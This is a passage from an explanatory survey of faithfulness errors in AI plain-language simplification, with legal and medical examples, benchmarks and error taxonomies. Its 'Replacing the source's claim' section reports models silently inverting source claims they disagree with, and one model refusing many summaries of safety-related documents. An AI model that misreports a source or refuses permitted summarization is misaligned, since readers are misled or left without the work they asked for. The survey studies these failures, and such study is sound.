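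An *unsupported interpretation* adds a reading or an evaluation that the source does not contain. For example, GPT-4o accepted a summary of the same mortgage case with the claim that it would be better to treat the contract as voidable than as void, which the court had not said.

A simplifier can also *misexplain a term*, for example by confusing those two words. A void contract never had legal effect, whereas a voidable one stands until someone entitled to cancel it does so. If a plain-language version of the ruling said that the contract "could be cancelled", a reader in the plaintiff's position might think they still had to act, perhaps before a deadline.

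Everyday words cause similar trouble. Ding and colleagues cite a golf report about five holes-in-one in a day, equalling a record from 2002. According to a summary, Camilo Villegas tied the record by scoring two of them. In a dialogue from Ferracane and colleagues, Alyssa mocks a singer's national anthem, saying the best part is that the singer "acts like she nailed it". In the summary, Alyssa likes the performance.

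### Additions that readers need

A ban on adding anything would rule out good simplification. For *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators with biomedical degrees compared 200 plain-language summaries, mostly of Cochrane reviews, with the abstracts of the same papers. They labelled 44% of the 2,740 summary sentences as explanations that add content, and 66% of those had no support in the abstract. About 29% of all the sentences would therefore fail a strict check against the abstract, even though the papers' own authors wrote them.

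That share may be higher than usual, because You and Guo chose the most readable summaries, which may explain more than others do. The summaries' authors also knew their full papers, which may contain some of the missing support. But the same check would apply to a program that simplifies an abstract and adds equally useful explanations.

The annotators often disagreed about whether a sentence added anything at all, with a kappa of only 0.43. You and Guo re-examined five disagreements and found that in most, either the annotators differed over whether an explanation went beyond the abstract or one annotator had overlooked the supporting passage.

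The PlainQAFact metric first classifies each sentence as either restating the abstract or explaining something. It then generates questions from the sentence and looks for the answers in the abstract, adding medical textbooks and a clinical reference work if the sentence is an explanation. On summaries consisting only of explanations, the extra sources raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.81. Researchers created the false sentences in this test by having GPT-4o alter the originals. On a set of summaries written by language models, the metric reached an AUROC of only 0.66, compared with 0.86 for the older QuestEval, though that set had just 33 non-factual summaries and unreliable labels.

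### Circumstantial inference

Some additions are guesses based on clues in the source, which Ferracane and colleagues call *circumstantial inference*. In one dialogue, Greg greets Betsy with "Hi, honey" and they argue about who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", though neither of them says so. The researchers connect such guesses to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers leave out what their listeners already know, so a summarizer has to guess what they left unsaid.

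In the study, GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarized everyday dialogues. Two linguists marked every unsupported or distorted passage, and one of the researchers sorted the errors into types. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the two models' errors but only 1% of the errors of BART, an older model trained specifically for summarization. Logical errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, made up 17% of the two models' errors, compared with over half of BART's.

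The newer models made more errors that readers would believe, and the metrics of the time could not detect them. On the two models' summaries, SummaC and the question-based metrics had balanced accuracies of 40% to 50%, no better than chance. ChatGPT reached about 60% with a single general prompt and 70% with a separate prompt for each type of error plus a few examples. The study is more than two years old, so current models may guess less often or more accurately.

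Ferracane and colleagues argue that such inferences can be reasonable in casual conversation but are riskier elsewhere. Their example is a summary that infers a patient has diabetes from talk about blood sugar.

### Telling a clarification from an error

Four questions separate most legitimate clarifications from errors:

- **Does the addition follow from the source and the ordinary meaning of its words?** If it does, it is a restatement and needs no further support.
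- **Can someone confirm it?** Ding and colleagues required a reliable web page for every sentence that they labelled as depending on outside knowledge. For simplified text, the confirmation should also cover the same country, period and group of people as the source.
- **Does the wording keep it separate from the source's own claims?** Words such as "so" and "the study shows" attribute the addition to the source.
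- **Could it change what the reader concludes or does?** If it could, it has to hold in every case the source covers, including unusual ones.

An explanation of what a philatelist is follows from the source. An addition that does not follow from the source can still be legitimate if someone can confirm it, the text does not attribute it to the source, and it does not lead the reader to a conclusion that the source rules out. A note on how to write a letter to a landlord could meet these three conditions. Output B's conclusion has at least two problems, since it does not follow from the source and the text attributes it to the source.

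Careful readers disagree about some cases. Ding and colleagues re-examined summaries that other annotators had labelled for FaithBench. One article reports that a chemical plant "was hit by another explosion in July 2013", and the summary calls this the plant's last explosion. Two of FaithBench's three annotators marked the sentence as questionable, while Ding and colleagues classed it as dependent on outside knowledge. The second label is more useful because it points an editor to a search, which might rule out a later explosion where the article cannot. Until someone has checked, "an earlier explosion in July 2013" would be safer.

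In another article, about a Russian jet that Turkey shot down, Turkey insists that the jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and Russia says the jet was in Syrian airspace. According to the summary, Turkey claims that the jet ignored warnings to leave *Syrian* airspace. The FaithBench annotators all rejected this, but Ding and colleagues consider it ambiguous because "its" could refer to more than one country. The original annotators seem to be right, because the summary's reading, though grammatically possible, has both governments placing the jet over Syria and so removes their main disagreement.

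The family relationships in the dialogues are harder to judge. In a second example from Ferracane and colleagues, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey" and has no time to come home with a video game, and the summary describes Peyton as a daughter. But Peyton could be Cameron's partner, since Greg also called Betsy "honey" and GPT-4 evidently took those two to be a couple. "Their son" has better support because Greg and Betsy share the kindergarten run, though Johnny could be a stepson or a nephew. Such guesses do little harm in a summary of a family chat, but in a simplified custody agreement or benefits letter the relationship could determine who has which rights, so the writer should leave it out or ask.

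### What added explanations cost in accuracy

Models can add unsupported claims even when instructed to use only the source. In *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were instructed to use only the trial record when summarizing 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One annotator rated 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. "Unsupported claims" had the lowest average, at 1.55, so at least 23 of the 51 outputs received a 1. The next lowest, factual accuracy, averaged 2.29.

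This is weak evidence for wrong inferences in particular. Nobody checked the single annotator's ratings, and the category covers any claim that goes beyond the trial data, so it could include both a correct explanation of a disease and an exaggerated benefit. When Williams added related research abstracts to the prompts, an entailment classifier marked a larger share of sentences as supported by the trial record, but only by about 1.3 percentage points.

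Accurate background can still mislead. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training each read summaries of six medical reviews. Experts wrote three of the summaries. For the other three, participants first put questions to a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, and the model then wrote a new summary tailored to their questions. Participants scored 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension with the tailored summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones. Tailoring may not explain the whole gain, because everyone read the expert summaries first and the tailored ones were shorter.

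Thirteen participants did worse with the tailored summaries, five of them by more than one point. Chan and colleagues read those five participants' conversations. In one, about programmes to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare centres, the chatbot described what such programmes often include. The review had found little or no effect, but the participant chose answers opposite to its conclusions. In another, about two drugs, the chatbot emphasized that they were recommended for children older than two. The test question was about safety in children *younger* than two, and the participant chose the older group. Some of the declines could be chance, and these are the researchers' interpretations of single conversations, but they suggest that an explanation's emphasis matters as well as its accuracy.

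Participants' ratings of the summaries barely correlated with how well they understood them, so reader satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation worked.

In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without a profile of the reader's education, health knowledge and interests. GPT-5.2 then checked claims that restated the abstract against the abstract, and checked added explanations against five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. Full support counted as 1 and partial support as 0.5.

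| Model | Restated claims, no profile | Restated claims, with profile | Explanations, no profile | Explanations, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.671 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.642 | 0.509 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.606 | 0.505 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.628 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.919 | 0.865 | 0.596 | 0.456 |

Both scores fell for every model when it had the profile, and the score for explanations usually fell much further. A claim with no support in the five retrieved passages scored 0 even if it was true, and an explanation fitted to one reader's interests may be less likely to match a research abstract. A score of 0.515 therefore does not mean that about half of the explanations were false. The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with the majority of three medical annotators on 91% of 77 claims.

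### Replacing the source's claim

A model can also reverse a source because it disagrees with it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair use the same text, which presents a claim as the finding of a large study. In one, the claim agrees with what models generally believe, and in the other it conflicts. The researchers had 22 versions of models from eight families summarize the documents, and another model labelled the results. The *FaithGap* is the difference between two rates:

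> FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees with the claim − share when it disagrees

Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was close to zero for disputed historical and political claims, on which the models had no firm belief. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points in the 8B version and 26.1 in the 70B version, and it rose to 40.7 when the 70B version reasoned step by step before summarizing.

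The gap counts several kinds of behaviour as unfaithful, and some are much worse than others. A model might refuse to write the summary, weaken "confirmed" to "claims", add a correction, or state the opposite of the source without telling the reader, which Zahraei and colleagues call *silent inversion*. A refusal is unhelpful, but unlike a silent inversion, it does not give the reader a false account of the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap with a plain prompt, but on safety-related documents it refused 46.6% of the time and silently inverted the claim only 1.3% of the time.

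By contrast, the share of summaries with silent inversions on the same kind of document rose from 6.2% to 46.9% for Tulu-3 70B, an open model, after *direct preference optimization*. In this training stage, a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that training on these pairs penalizes a model more for repeating a harmful claim than for misreporting a document.

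Suppose a document states that a large study confirmed that antibiotics cure influenza. This is false because a virus causes the disease, so a summary that repeated the claim would pass a faithfulness check but fail a factuality check.

| Output | Faithfulness check | Factuality check |
|---|---|---|
| "A large study confirmed that antibiotics cure influenza." | Passes | Fails |
| "A large study confirmed that antibiotics do not cure influenza." | Fails | Probably passes |
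| "The document says that a large study confirmed that antibiotics cure influenza. Note: this is wrong, because influenza is a virus." | First sentence passes; the note fails a strict check | Passes if the checker treats the first sentence as a report |

A factuality check of the medical claim alone would score the second output higher, although it misreports the study. A metric that accepts support from either the source or outside references could make the same mistake. PlainQAFact might do so if its classifier labeled the inverted claim an added explanation and the metric then found support for it in a textbook.

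Zahraei and colleagues count the third output as faithful because it reports the claim and keeps the disclaimer separate. The same approach is usually best for simplified text. If a lease says the tenant must pay for all repairs and a model believes the clause is unlawful, a plain-language version saying the landlord pays would hide the clause the tenant needs to challenge. A version that only repeats the clause could lead the tenant to pay a bill they don't owe.

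## Misapplied principles and incorrect examples

A text can state a rule correctly and still misapply it. Output C restates the tenancy rule in full but then says that Lan, who "broke her own boiler, wrote to the landlord and waited 31 days", can end her lease, although the exception covers her.

*Rule application* means working out what a general rule implies for particular facts. German lawyers call it *subsumption*, and German law students learn to write it out in four steps, as Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenGER*, a collection of test cases in German law:

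1. Name the rule that might apply.
2. Explain what each of its conditions means.
3. Match the facts of the case to each condition.
4. State the result.

Output C goes from the facts to the result without connecting "broke her own boiler" to "caused the defect". Most examples in plain-language texts skip the same step because a story full of legal analysis would no longer be simple, so the reader has to trust that the writer matched the facts to the rule.

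### Irrelevant and incorrect examples

An example is *irrelevant* if the rule does not govern the case. Suppose a simplified version of the tenancy rule adds that Minh found a cheaper flat and gave his landlord two months' notice. Another law may well let Minh leave, but his story doesn't illustrate the rule about defects and repairs. An example is *incorrect* if the rule does govern the case but the example reaches the wrong conclusion, as Output C does. Incorrect examples can do more harm than irrelevant ones because they can mislead readers into breaking a lease.

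An example can be relevant even if the rule gives no right to leave in that case. If Hoa reports a broken boiler only by telephone, the rule still applies to her situation, but the 30 days have not started. A story that said so would be a good example, and perhaps more useful than one in which everything goes right.

### Why a comparison with the source has nothing to check

A decompose-then-verify metric might split Output C into seven claims:

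1. A tenant may be able to end the lease early over a serious defect.
2. The landlord has 30 days from written notice to repair it.
3. The tenant has no such right if they caused the defect.
4. Lan broke her own boiler.
5. Lan wrote to the landlord.
6. Lan waited 31 days.
7. Lan can now end her lease.

The rule supports the first three claims but doesn't mention Lan. If the metric excludes the other four claims as illustration, the score is 3/3, or 1.0. If it counts them as unsupported, the score is 3/7, or 0.43. If the simplifier had instead written that Lan's boiler wore out from age and kept the rest of the story, the example would be correct, but each method would give it the same score as it gives the incorrect example.

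Searching more widely does not help, because the tenant and the boiler are invented and no web page can confirm claims about them. Only claim 7 can be wrong, and the error appears only when someone reads it together with claims 3 and 4. A metric that checks each claim separately never compares them. A lenient checker might even accept claim 7, because the rule is about tenants ending leases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls such a source a "near-miss authority", meaning it is on the right topic but does not support the claim that matters.

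### Checking the conditions one by one

A check that works treats the example as a small legal case. The checker lists every condition and exception in the rule, looks for the fact in the story that bears on each one, works out the result, and only then compares it with the example's conclusion. For Output C, the check looks like this:

| Part of the rule | Lan's story | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The defect is serious | Her boiler is broken | Met, if she depends on it for heat |
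| The tenant gave written notice | She wrote to the landlord | Met |
| The landlord has not made the repair within 30 days | She waited 31 days | Met, if the boiler is still broken |
| Exception: the tenant caused the defect | She broke it herself | The exception applies |
| Result | "She can now end her lease" | Wrong: this rule gives her no right to leave |

A corrected example should say that Lan cannot use this rule, not that she has to stay, because another clause of the lease might still let her leave.

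The table also shows that the story never says the boiler was still broken on day 31. That omission is harmless because readers will assume it was, but other omissions can mislead them. For example, "Hoa's boiler failed in January, and in March she legally ended her lease" is consistent with the rule, which allows this if Hoa gave written notice and the landlord did not make the repair in time. But a reader would probably conclude that waiting is enough. When an example shows someone gaining a right, the checker should therefore reject it if any condition is missing from the story or not met.

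The check can miss errors if its list of conditions is incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), an answer key built with AI reached a different outcome from human-style adjudication on 18 of 60 cases. In the disagreements that the researchers inspected, the key had tested one clause, but a second clause decided the case. For instance, the key approved an application that met a rule on transformer capacity, although an eligibility clause in a later regulation barred it. The same mistake is easy to make with simplified statutes because an exception is often in a different article from the rule it limits.

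Vague words cause a different problem. A careful checker could argue either way about whether a boiler that fails in July is a "serious defect". *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), which compares formal versions of legal provisions by the decisions they lead to, has a separate category for disagreements in which a reasonable expert could defend both readings. Some evidence suggests that models also find vague provisions harder. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-4o departed from the law only in the conditions where it had to apply a *standard*, which leaves room for judgment, and not where it had to apply a fixed rule. A writer can avoid the problem by choosing a clear case, such as a flat without heating in January.

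### Defining a concept and using it

People tend to trust an example more if the explanation before it is correct. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), tests whether that trust is justified. The title refers to Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they did not.

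The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Each model then did three kinds of task using the concepts it had defined correctly. The "potemkin rate" is the share of wrong answers on these tasks, doubled for classification so that guessing would score 1.

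| Task | Published rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Writing an example is the closest of the three tasks to what a simplifier does. The error rate for this task ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL, but these figures are rough because each model wrote at most one example per concept.

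*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it, but students often memorize definitions for exams without being able to apply them. The post also says that doubling the error rates makes them look bigger. That is fair for classification, but the post halves all three columns, which understates the errors in writing and editing. The missing comparison weakens the paper's claim that the models misunderstand concepts in ways that no human would. It matters less for simplified text, where the question is whether a correct explanation guarantees a correct example, and for these models it clearly did not.

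Mancoridis and colleagues also had models judge their own examples in a separate query. On average, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, with GPT-4o at 32% and the reasoning model o3-mini below 2%. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases but got 39% of the writing tasks wrong, so asking a model whether its own example is right may catch few of its mistakes.

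In *KLEAR*, published in November, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models than these and separated knowledge from application more carefully. They rewrote Korean exam questions into harder versions that required the same knowledge. At the middle level, only one rule was relevant, and the model had to judge whether the facts met its conditions. At the top level, two or more rules competed, and the model had to decide which one governed the case. Lan's story is closest to the top level, because the general right and the exception both seem to fit.

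The table shows accuracy on questions built from the same 30 originals.

| Model | One rule to apply | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| A.X K1 | 51.7% | 21.7% |

With only 30 originals, Sonnet's drop amounts to a few questions, but its score on the full set of 287 fell by a similar percentage, from 92.3% to 81.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol showed no drop on either set, so not all language models have this gap between knowing a principle and applying it.

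Kim and colleagues then gave the models the relevant facts and rules, which fixed most errors at the middle level. When rules competed, accuracy still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3% across the eight models, and explaining how the rules related to each other added 2.9 to 15.3 points. A simplifier with the statute in its prompt is like the models before they received that explanation, since it has the rules but often no account of which one prevails. The scores are probably low for such easy source material because the researchers selected questions that a small model had answered wrongly.

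### Where legal reasoning goes wrong

Studies of legal problem-solving show errors at each step of rule application, starting with the choice of the rule. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older ones generally still govern earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts and claims from real Chinese judgments and asked them to name the correct version of each applicable provision. The score is the number of correct choices divided by the total number of provisions that either the model or the court selected.

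All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 0.70 when the court had applied the new Code and below 0.25 when it had applied an older statute. Most of the errors came from applying the new law to an old case. Missing legal knowledge does not explain this well, because the same models correctly identified which of two statutes a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time, and correctly answered over 80% of questions about when the new Code applies to earlier events. These multiple-choice questions were much easier than the main task, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between legal knowledge and its application.

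The effect of a hint is better evidence. Huang and colleagues reminded models to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied to them retroactively, without saying which version of the law to apply. On old-law cases, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.24 to 0.42 at its high reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from under 0.15 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to between 0.10 and 0.13. At least some models could do more of the reasoning than they did by default.

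The next step is matching the facts to the rule. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave models 175 multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure, along with the relevant rules. In one question, Marla, whose legal home was Montana, has moved to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans afterwards. A person's legal home is where they live with the intention of staying indefinitely. Many models concluded that Marla's was still Montana because the course lasts only two years. The correct answer is Denver, since a person with no definite plan to leave counts as intending to stay.

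Mishra and colleagues built a two-level taxonomy from answers like these. Errors in a reasoning step are misinterpretations, irrelevant steps or factual hallucinations. Misinterpretation, which includes applying a rule incompletely or incorrectly, was the most common. The taxonomy classifies errors in the conclusion by whether the answer is right and whether the steps before it are sound. One type is a right conclusion from a false premise, which matters for examples too. Suppose a text says that Lan's boiler wore out from age and that she can leave "because landlords must repair every defect". The conclusion about Lan may be right, but the reason is wrong and would mislead a reader with a dripping tap.

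The models in this study were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models. GPT-4o did best, with 78% of its reasoning steps free of errors and 74% of its final answers correct, but only 44.5% of its answers were correct in every step. GPT-4o also graded the answers, though it found about 87% of the errors that human annotators had marked in a sample from the other four models. The misinterpretation category is too broad to show how often a model stated a rule correctly and then misapplied it. A later benchmark for legal agents, *LexAgentHallu* (2026), is more specific, with separate labels for misstating a rule's elements and for getting its legal consequence wrong.

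A model can also apply one rule and ignore others that modify it. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) uses invented rules, which no model could have memorized. In one puzzle, a big fox has seven "ashen frosts", but putting it in a celestial garden triggers a chain of further rules that removes six of them. The model had all the rules but answered seven, ignoring the further rules much as Output C applies the general right and ignores the exception.

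BenGER is the most informative source on the final step, the conclusion. Nagl and colleagues tested 12 systems, including Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 581 published exam cases, 15 new ones and 531 short yes-or-no questions. On the new cases, Opus 4.7 averaged 69 points out of 100, compared with 50 for people, mostly law students, who worked without AI. The long answers had two leading error patterns. Some answers, most often from the strongest models, ran to over 2,000 words but matched facts to conditions poorly. Others, mainly from open models, argued competently from the wrong legal provision. Neither pattern was a wrong conclusion drawn from the right rule.

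In the short questions, 1,541 of 6,365 answers gave the wrong decision. In 222 of those, the grader rated the matching of facts as sound, so the "yes" or "no" contradicted correct reasoning. This happened in 4.4% of the strongest models' answers and 2.8% of the open models' answers, and it closely resembles the error in Output C. These counts depend on an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, which agreed only moderately with human graders about whether a model-written exam answer should pass (kappa 0.40).

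### From exam cases to examples for lay readers

A model writing an ordinary plain-language text has an easier task in some ways than the models in these tests. It has the rule in its prompt, whereas the models in BenGER and the Civil Code study had to recall the law. It can also invent facts that make the case easy to decide, such as a tenant whose boiler wears out in January and who writes to the landlord the same day, while exam authors prefer difficult cases. Error rates from these studies therefore probably overstate how often a current model would produce something like Output C from a one-sentence rule.

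The advantage shrinks when the example has to show where a rule stops applying. Readers often need this kind of example most, and it requires the model to handle a rule and its exception together, as KLEAR's hardest questions do. Real statutes also spread their conditions over several articles and take effect on specific dates. A story about a lease from before a new law took effect could mislead readers even if it matched every condition in the new text, and a model that favours newer law might miss the error.

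Exam graders in BenGER could compare answers with a model solution. Leaflets don't come with one, so an editor checking an invented example has to work out the correct result first, which a lay reader can't do.

Most of the tests also had models answer questions instead of inventing cases. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling* (2024) comes closer to testing examples for lay readers, because its models wrote stories explaining legal doctrines and questions about them. Two legal experts and GPT-4 answered the questions for 20 doctrines. When asked for the outcome of a new hypothetical case, GPT-4 agreed with each expert (kappa 0.92 and 0.77) more than the experts agreed with each other (0.68). This suggests that even an older model could handle short, clean cases about as well as an expert. But a model that answers a question correctly may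 still write a faulty story, so Le's count of incorrect examples in simplified Vietnamese law is more direct evidence.

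## How error taxonomies for simplified text are designed

Annotators need a name for the mistake in an example like Lan's before they can count how often a model makes it. An *error taxonomy* is a fixed list of defined error types that annotators use to label a text. A missing exception, a wrong deadline and a harmless addition can all produce the same score of 0.67. With labels, an editor can see what to repair, and a developer can see whether a model mostly drops conditions or mostly invents background.

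The designer of an error taxonomy must first choose whether annotators will mark single edits, sentences or whole documents. The missing "written notice" in Output A is easy to mark as one edit. The error in Output C is in how the last sentence of the story relates to the exception in the restated rule, so annotators must read the whole text to find it.

An error label can also describe either a symptom or a cause. Annotators can identify a symptom such as "deletion" by comparing the original with the simplified text, but they have to guess at a cause such as "misunderstood the rule". A model may leave out an exception to a rule because it misinterpreted "unless" or because it treated the exception as unimportant, and the output looks the same either way.

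If annotators can choose only one label per text, the counts add up to the number of labelled texts, but any second fault goes unrecorded. Overlapping labels let annotators record every fault, though they may count the same one twice. The designer must also decide whether to rate severity and who will annotate. Second-language learners can tell whether a sentence has become harder, but they may not notice that a summary gives the wrong drug dose or legal test.

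### Insertions, deletions and substitutions

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* introduced a taxonomy with only three categories. An *insertion* adds information, as when "to Alaska" is added to "I went on a trip last week". A *deletion* removes information, and a *substitution* changes it, as when a shelter's 100 cats become 200. On the earlier metrics, insertions lower precision and deletions lower recall.

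One rewrite can add and remove information at once, so each pair of sentences gets a separate label in every category. The label is 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a change that preserves the main idea, 2 for a change that does not, and −1 for gibberish. Three crowd workers who had passed a qualification test labelled each pair, and the majority label was final.

The workers labelled human-written simplifications as well as model outputs. In a sample from Newsela, a collection of news articles rewritten by professionals, they found a deletion in 84% of the sentence pairs, and 43% of the pairs lost the main idea. Many of these deletions are not mistakes. If an editor moves a detail into the next sentence, the article still contains it, but a comparison of single sentences counts it as deleted. The researchers acknowledge that they use "error" for some changes that other people would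 accept, so the scheme is closer to a taxonomy of changes than of errors.

The researchers used these labels to test existing metrics. SARI correlated only weakly with any type of error, and even the direction of the correlation varied between models and datasets. Scores from FactCC, the entailment classifier trained on artificial errors, correlated at 0.42 with deletions, 0.31 with insertions and 0.17 with substitutions. A simple measure of shared words did better than FactCC on deletions and insertions. Measures based on embeddings correlated fairly well with deletions but very little with substitutions, probably because changing "100" to "200" changes little else in the text. The study predates LLM judges, so it shows the weakness of the older metrics only.

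The three categories describe the visible error, so any of them can include a reasoning failure without identifying it. In one of the paper's examples, the original reports no difference in operating time or complication rates, but the simplified version says there was not enough evidence to determine whether an important difference existed. In another, studies with "methodological limitations" become studies "of poor quality". The first change confuses a finding with a lack of evidence, and the second draws a harsher conclusion than the source. The paper classes both as severe insertions, so an editor who saw only the label would look for a detail to cut.

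The severity scale has a similar gap. The tenancy rule's main idea is arguably that tenants can leave over an unrepaired defect, and Output A preserves it. An annotator could therefore rate its missing conditions 1, the level for details that hardly matter. The scale can capture a lost condition, since the missing phrase "in the Modified Version" received a 2 in the licence example from the first section. But annotators have to decide each time whether a condition belongs to the main idea. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* also reports that the milder deletions in model outputs were mostly single words or short phrases, usually modifiers. The word "written" in "written notice" is a modifier of this kind.

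### Labelling every edit

*SALSA*, the scheme that *Dancing Between Success and Failure* presents, asks for much more detail. The annotator works through four steps:

1. Mark each edit in the original and the simplified sentence, such as an insertion, a deletion or a sentence split.
2. Decide whether the edit leaves the reader with less, the same, more or different information.
3. Choose one of 21 edit types.
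4. Rate how much the edit helps or harms, from 1 (minor) to 3 (major).

Eight of SALSA's 21 edit types are successful or trivial edits, such as paraphrase and elaboration, and the other 13 are errors. SALSA records successes because a scheme that counts only errors favours a model that copies the source over one that rewrites extensively and makes a few errors. It uses the types *contradiction* and *factual error* instead of "hallucination" because researchers define that term so differently.

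Six trained undergraduates made 19,000 annotations on 840 simplified sentences or short passages. The error rate depended heavily on whether it was measured per edit or per simplification. Only 9% of the edits by GPT-3.5, prompted with examples, were errors, compared with 6% for human writers. Yet 63% of the simplifications by GPT-3.5 and MUSS, an older model, contained at least one error. The rate per simplification would matter more to a reader of the simplified text.

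Annotators label a cut a successful "generalization" if they consider the missing words unnecessary, and a "bad deletion" otherwise. Bad deletions made up 35% of the human writers' errors but only 8% of GPT-3.5's, and annotators often disagreed about whether the human cuts were errors.

In one of SALSA's training examples, the original sentence says that if glycolysis evolved relatively late, it would probably not be as universal in organisms as it is. The simplified sentence drops the "if" clause and keeps the rest. The training material rates this deletion 3, the highest severity, because the word "it" no longer refers to anything, but does not mention that the reader has also lost the condition. An annotator trained on this example might rate the deletion less severely if the simplifier had kept the word "glycolysis" and cut the rest of the clause.

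SALSA combines the ratings into one score, which is a sum over all the edits:

> score = sum of [exp(edit length ÷ total length) × weight of the edit type × rating]

The weights come from a regression on people's ratings of whole sentences, and researchers can adjust them for a particular field. Longer edits count somewhat more. Because successes and errors enter the same sum, several good paraphrases can offset a deleted exception, much as a FActScore can be high despite a wrong claim if the other claims are correct.

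In *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*, Wu and Arase (2024) argue that 21 linguistic types are too many for annotators to apply consistently. They instead use seven types based on the outcome for the reader: harder words, harder grammar, meaning altered by wording, meaning altered by structure, a name replaced by something vague, repetition, and hallucination. Three second-language learners labelled 1,800 sentence pairs and resolved their disagreements in eight discussions totalling 24 hours.

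The shorter list has no label for omissions. On news sentences, an older model called Control-T5 often deleted most of the sentence. Annotators gave its outputs an average of 1.16 for preserving meaning, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 3. But in a sample of 300 of these outputs, the error annotators marked a problem in only 115. Most of the others had probably lost important content in a way that no label described.

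### Defining errors with sets of facts

Vendeville and colleagues also criticize SALSA. They object that it omits some kinds of error and defines others loosely, and that matching passages between two long documents takes too much time. Their taxonomy labels whole sentences. It has 14 types in four groups:

- **Fluency:** random text, broken syntax, self-contradiction, small grammar or punctuation errors, and redundancy.
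- **Alignment:** wrong formatting, and extra material such as a new question.
- **Information:** factuality hallucination, faithfulness hallucination and topic shift.
- **Simplification:** overgeneralization, overspecification, loss of informative content and out-of-scope generation.

The groups are partly based on cause, since they are meant to show why the model made an error. An error in the last group, for example, suggests that the model misunderstood the task of simplification. Annotators have to guess at the cause because they see only the text.

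The definitions treat a text as a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Let S be the facts in the source and G the facts in the simplified text. T contains all facts on the source's topic, I the facts important for the intended reader, X the facts that contradict the source, and F the false facts. The sign ∩ means "in both sets", and a minus sign removes the second set's members from the first.

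| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Topic shift | G − T |
| Faithfulness hallucination | G ∩ T ∩ X |
| Factuality hallucination | (G ∩ T ∩ F) − X |
| Loss of informative content | (S ∩ I) − G |
| Out-of-scope generation | G − I |
| Clarification (not an error) | (G ∩ I) − S |
| Summarization (not an error) | (S − I) − G |

Suppose a source says that researchers are focusing on autonomous vehicles. "Researchers are not at all interested in autonomous vehicles" is a faithfulness hallucination because it contradicts the source. "Autonomous vehicles are vehicles that can fly" is a factuality hallucination because the source does not mention flying and the claim contradicts general knowledge. Whether a simplification has lost informative content depends on its intended reader, so someone has to describe that reader before annotation starts.

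Some of the labels overlap by definition. Vendeville and colleagues assume that the source is true and that every important fact is true and on topic. A fact that contradicts the source is therefore false and cannot be important, so every faithfulness hallucination is also an out-of-scope generation. So is every topic shift, because an off-topic fact cannot be important either. The formula for out-of-scope generation is also broader than its description, "new and not important", because it does not exclude facts from the source. Taken literally, it counts keeping an unimportant detail from the source as an error.

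*Overgeneralization* compares two facts that differ in one element. Call the element e₁ in the source and e₂ in the simplified text:

> e₁ ⊂ e₂, and the source fact does not imply the simplified fact

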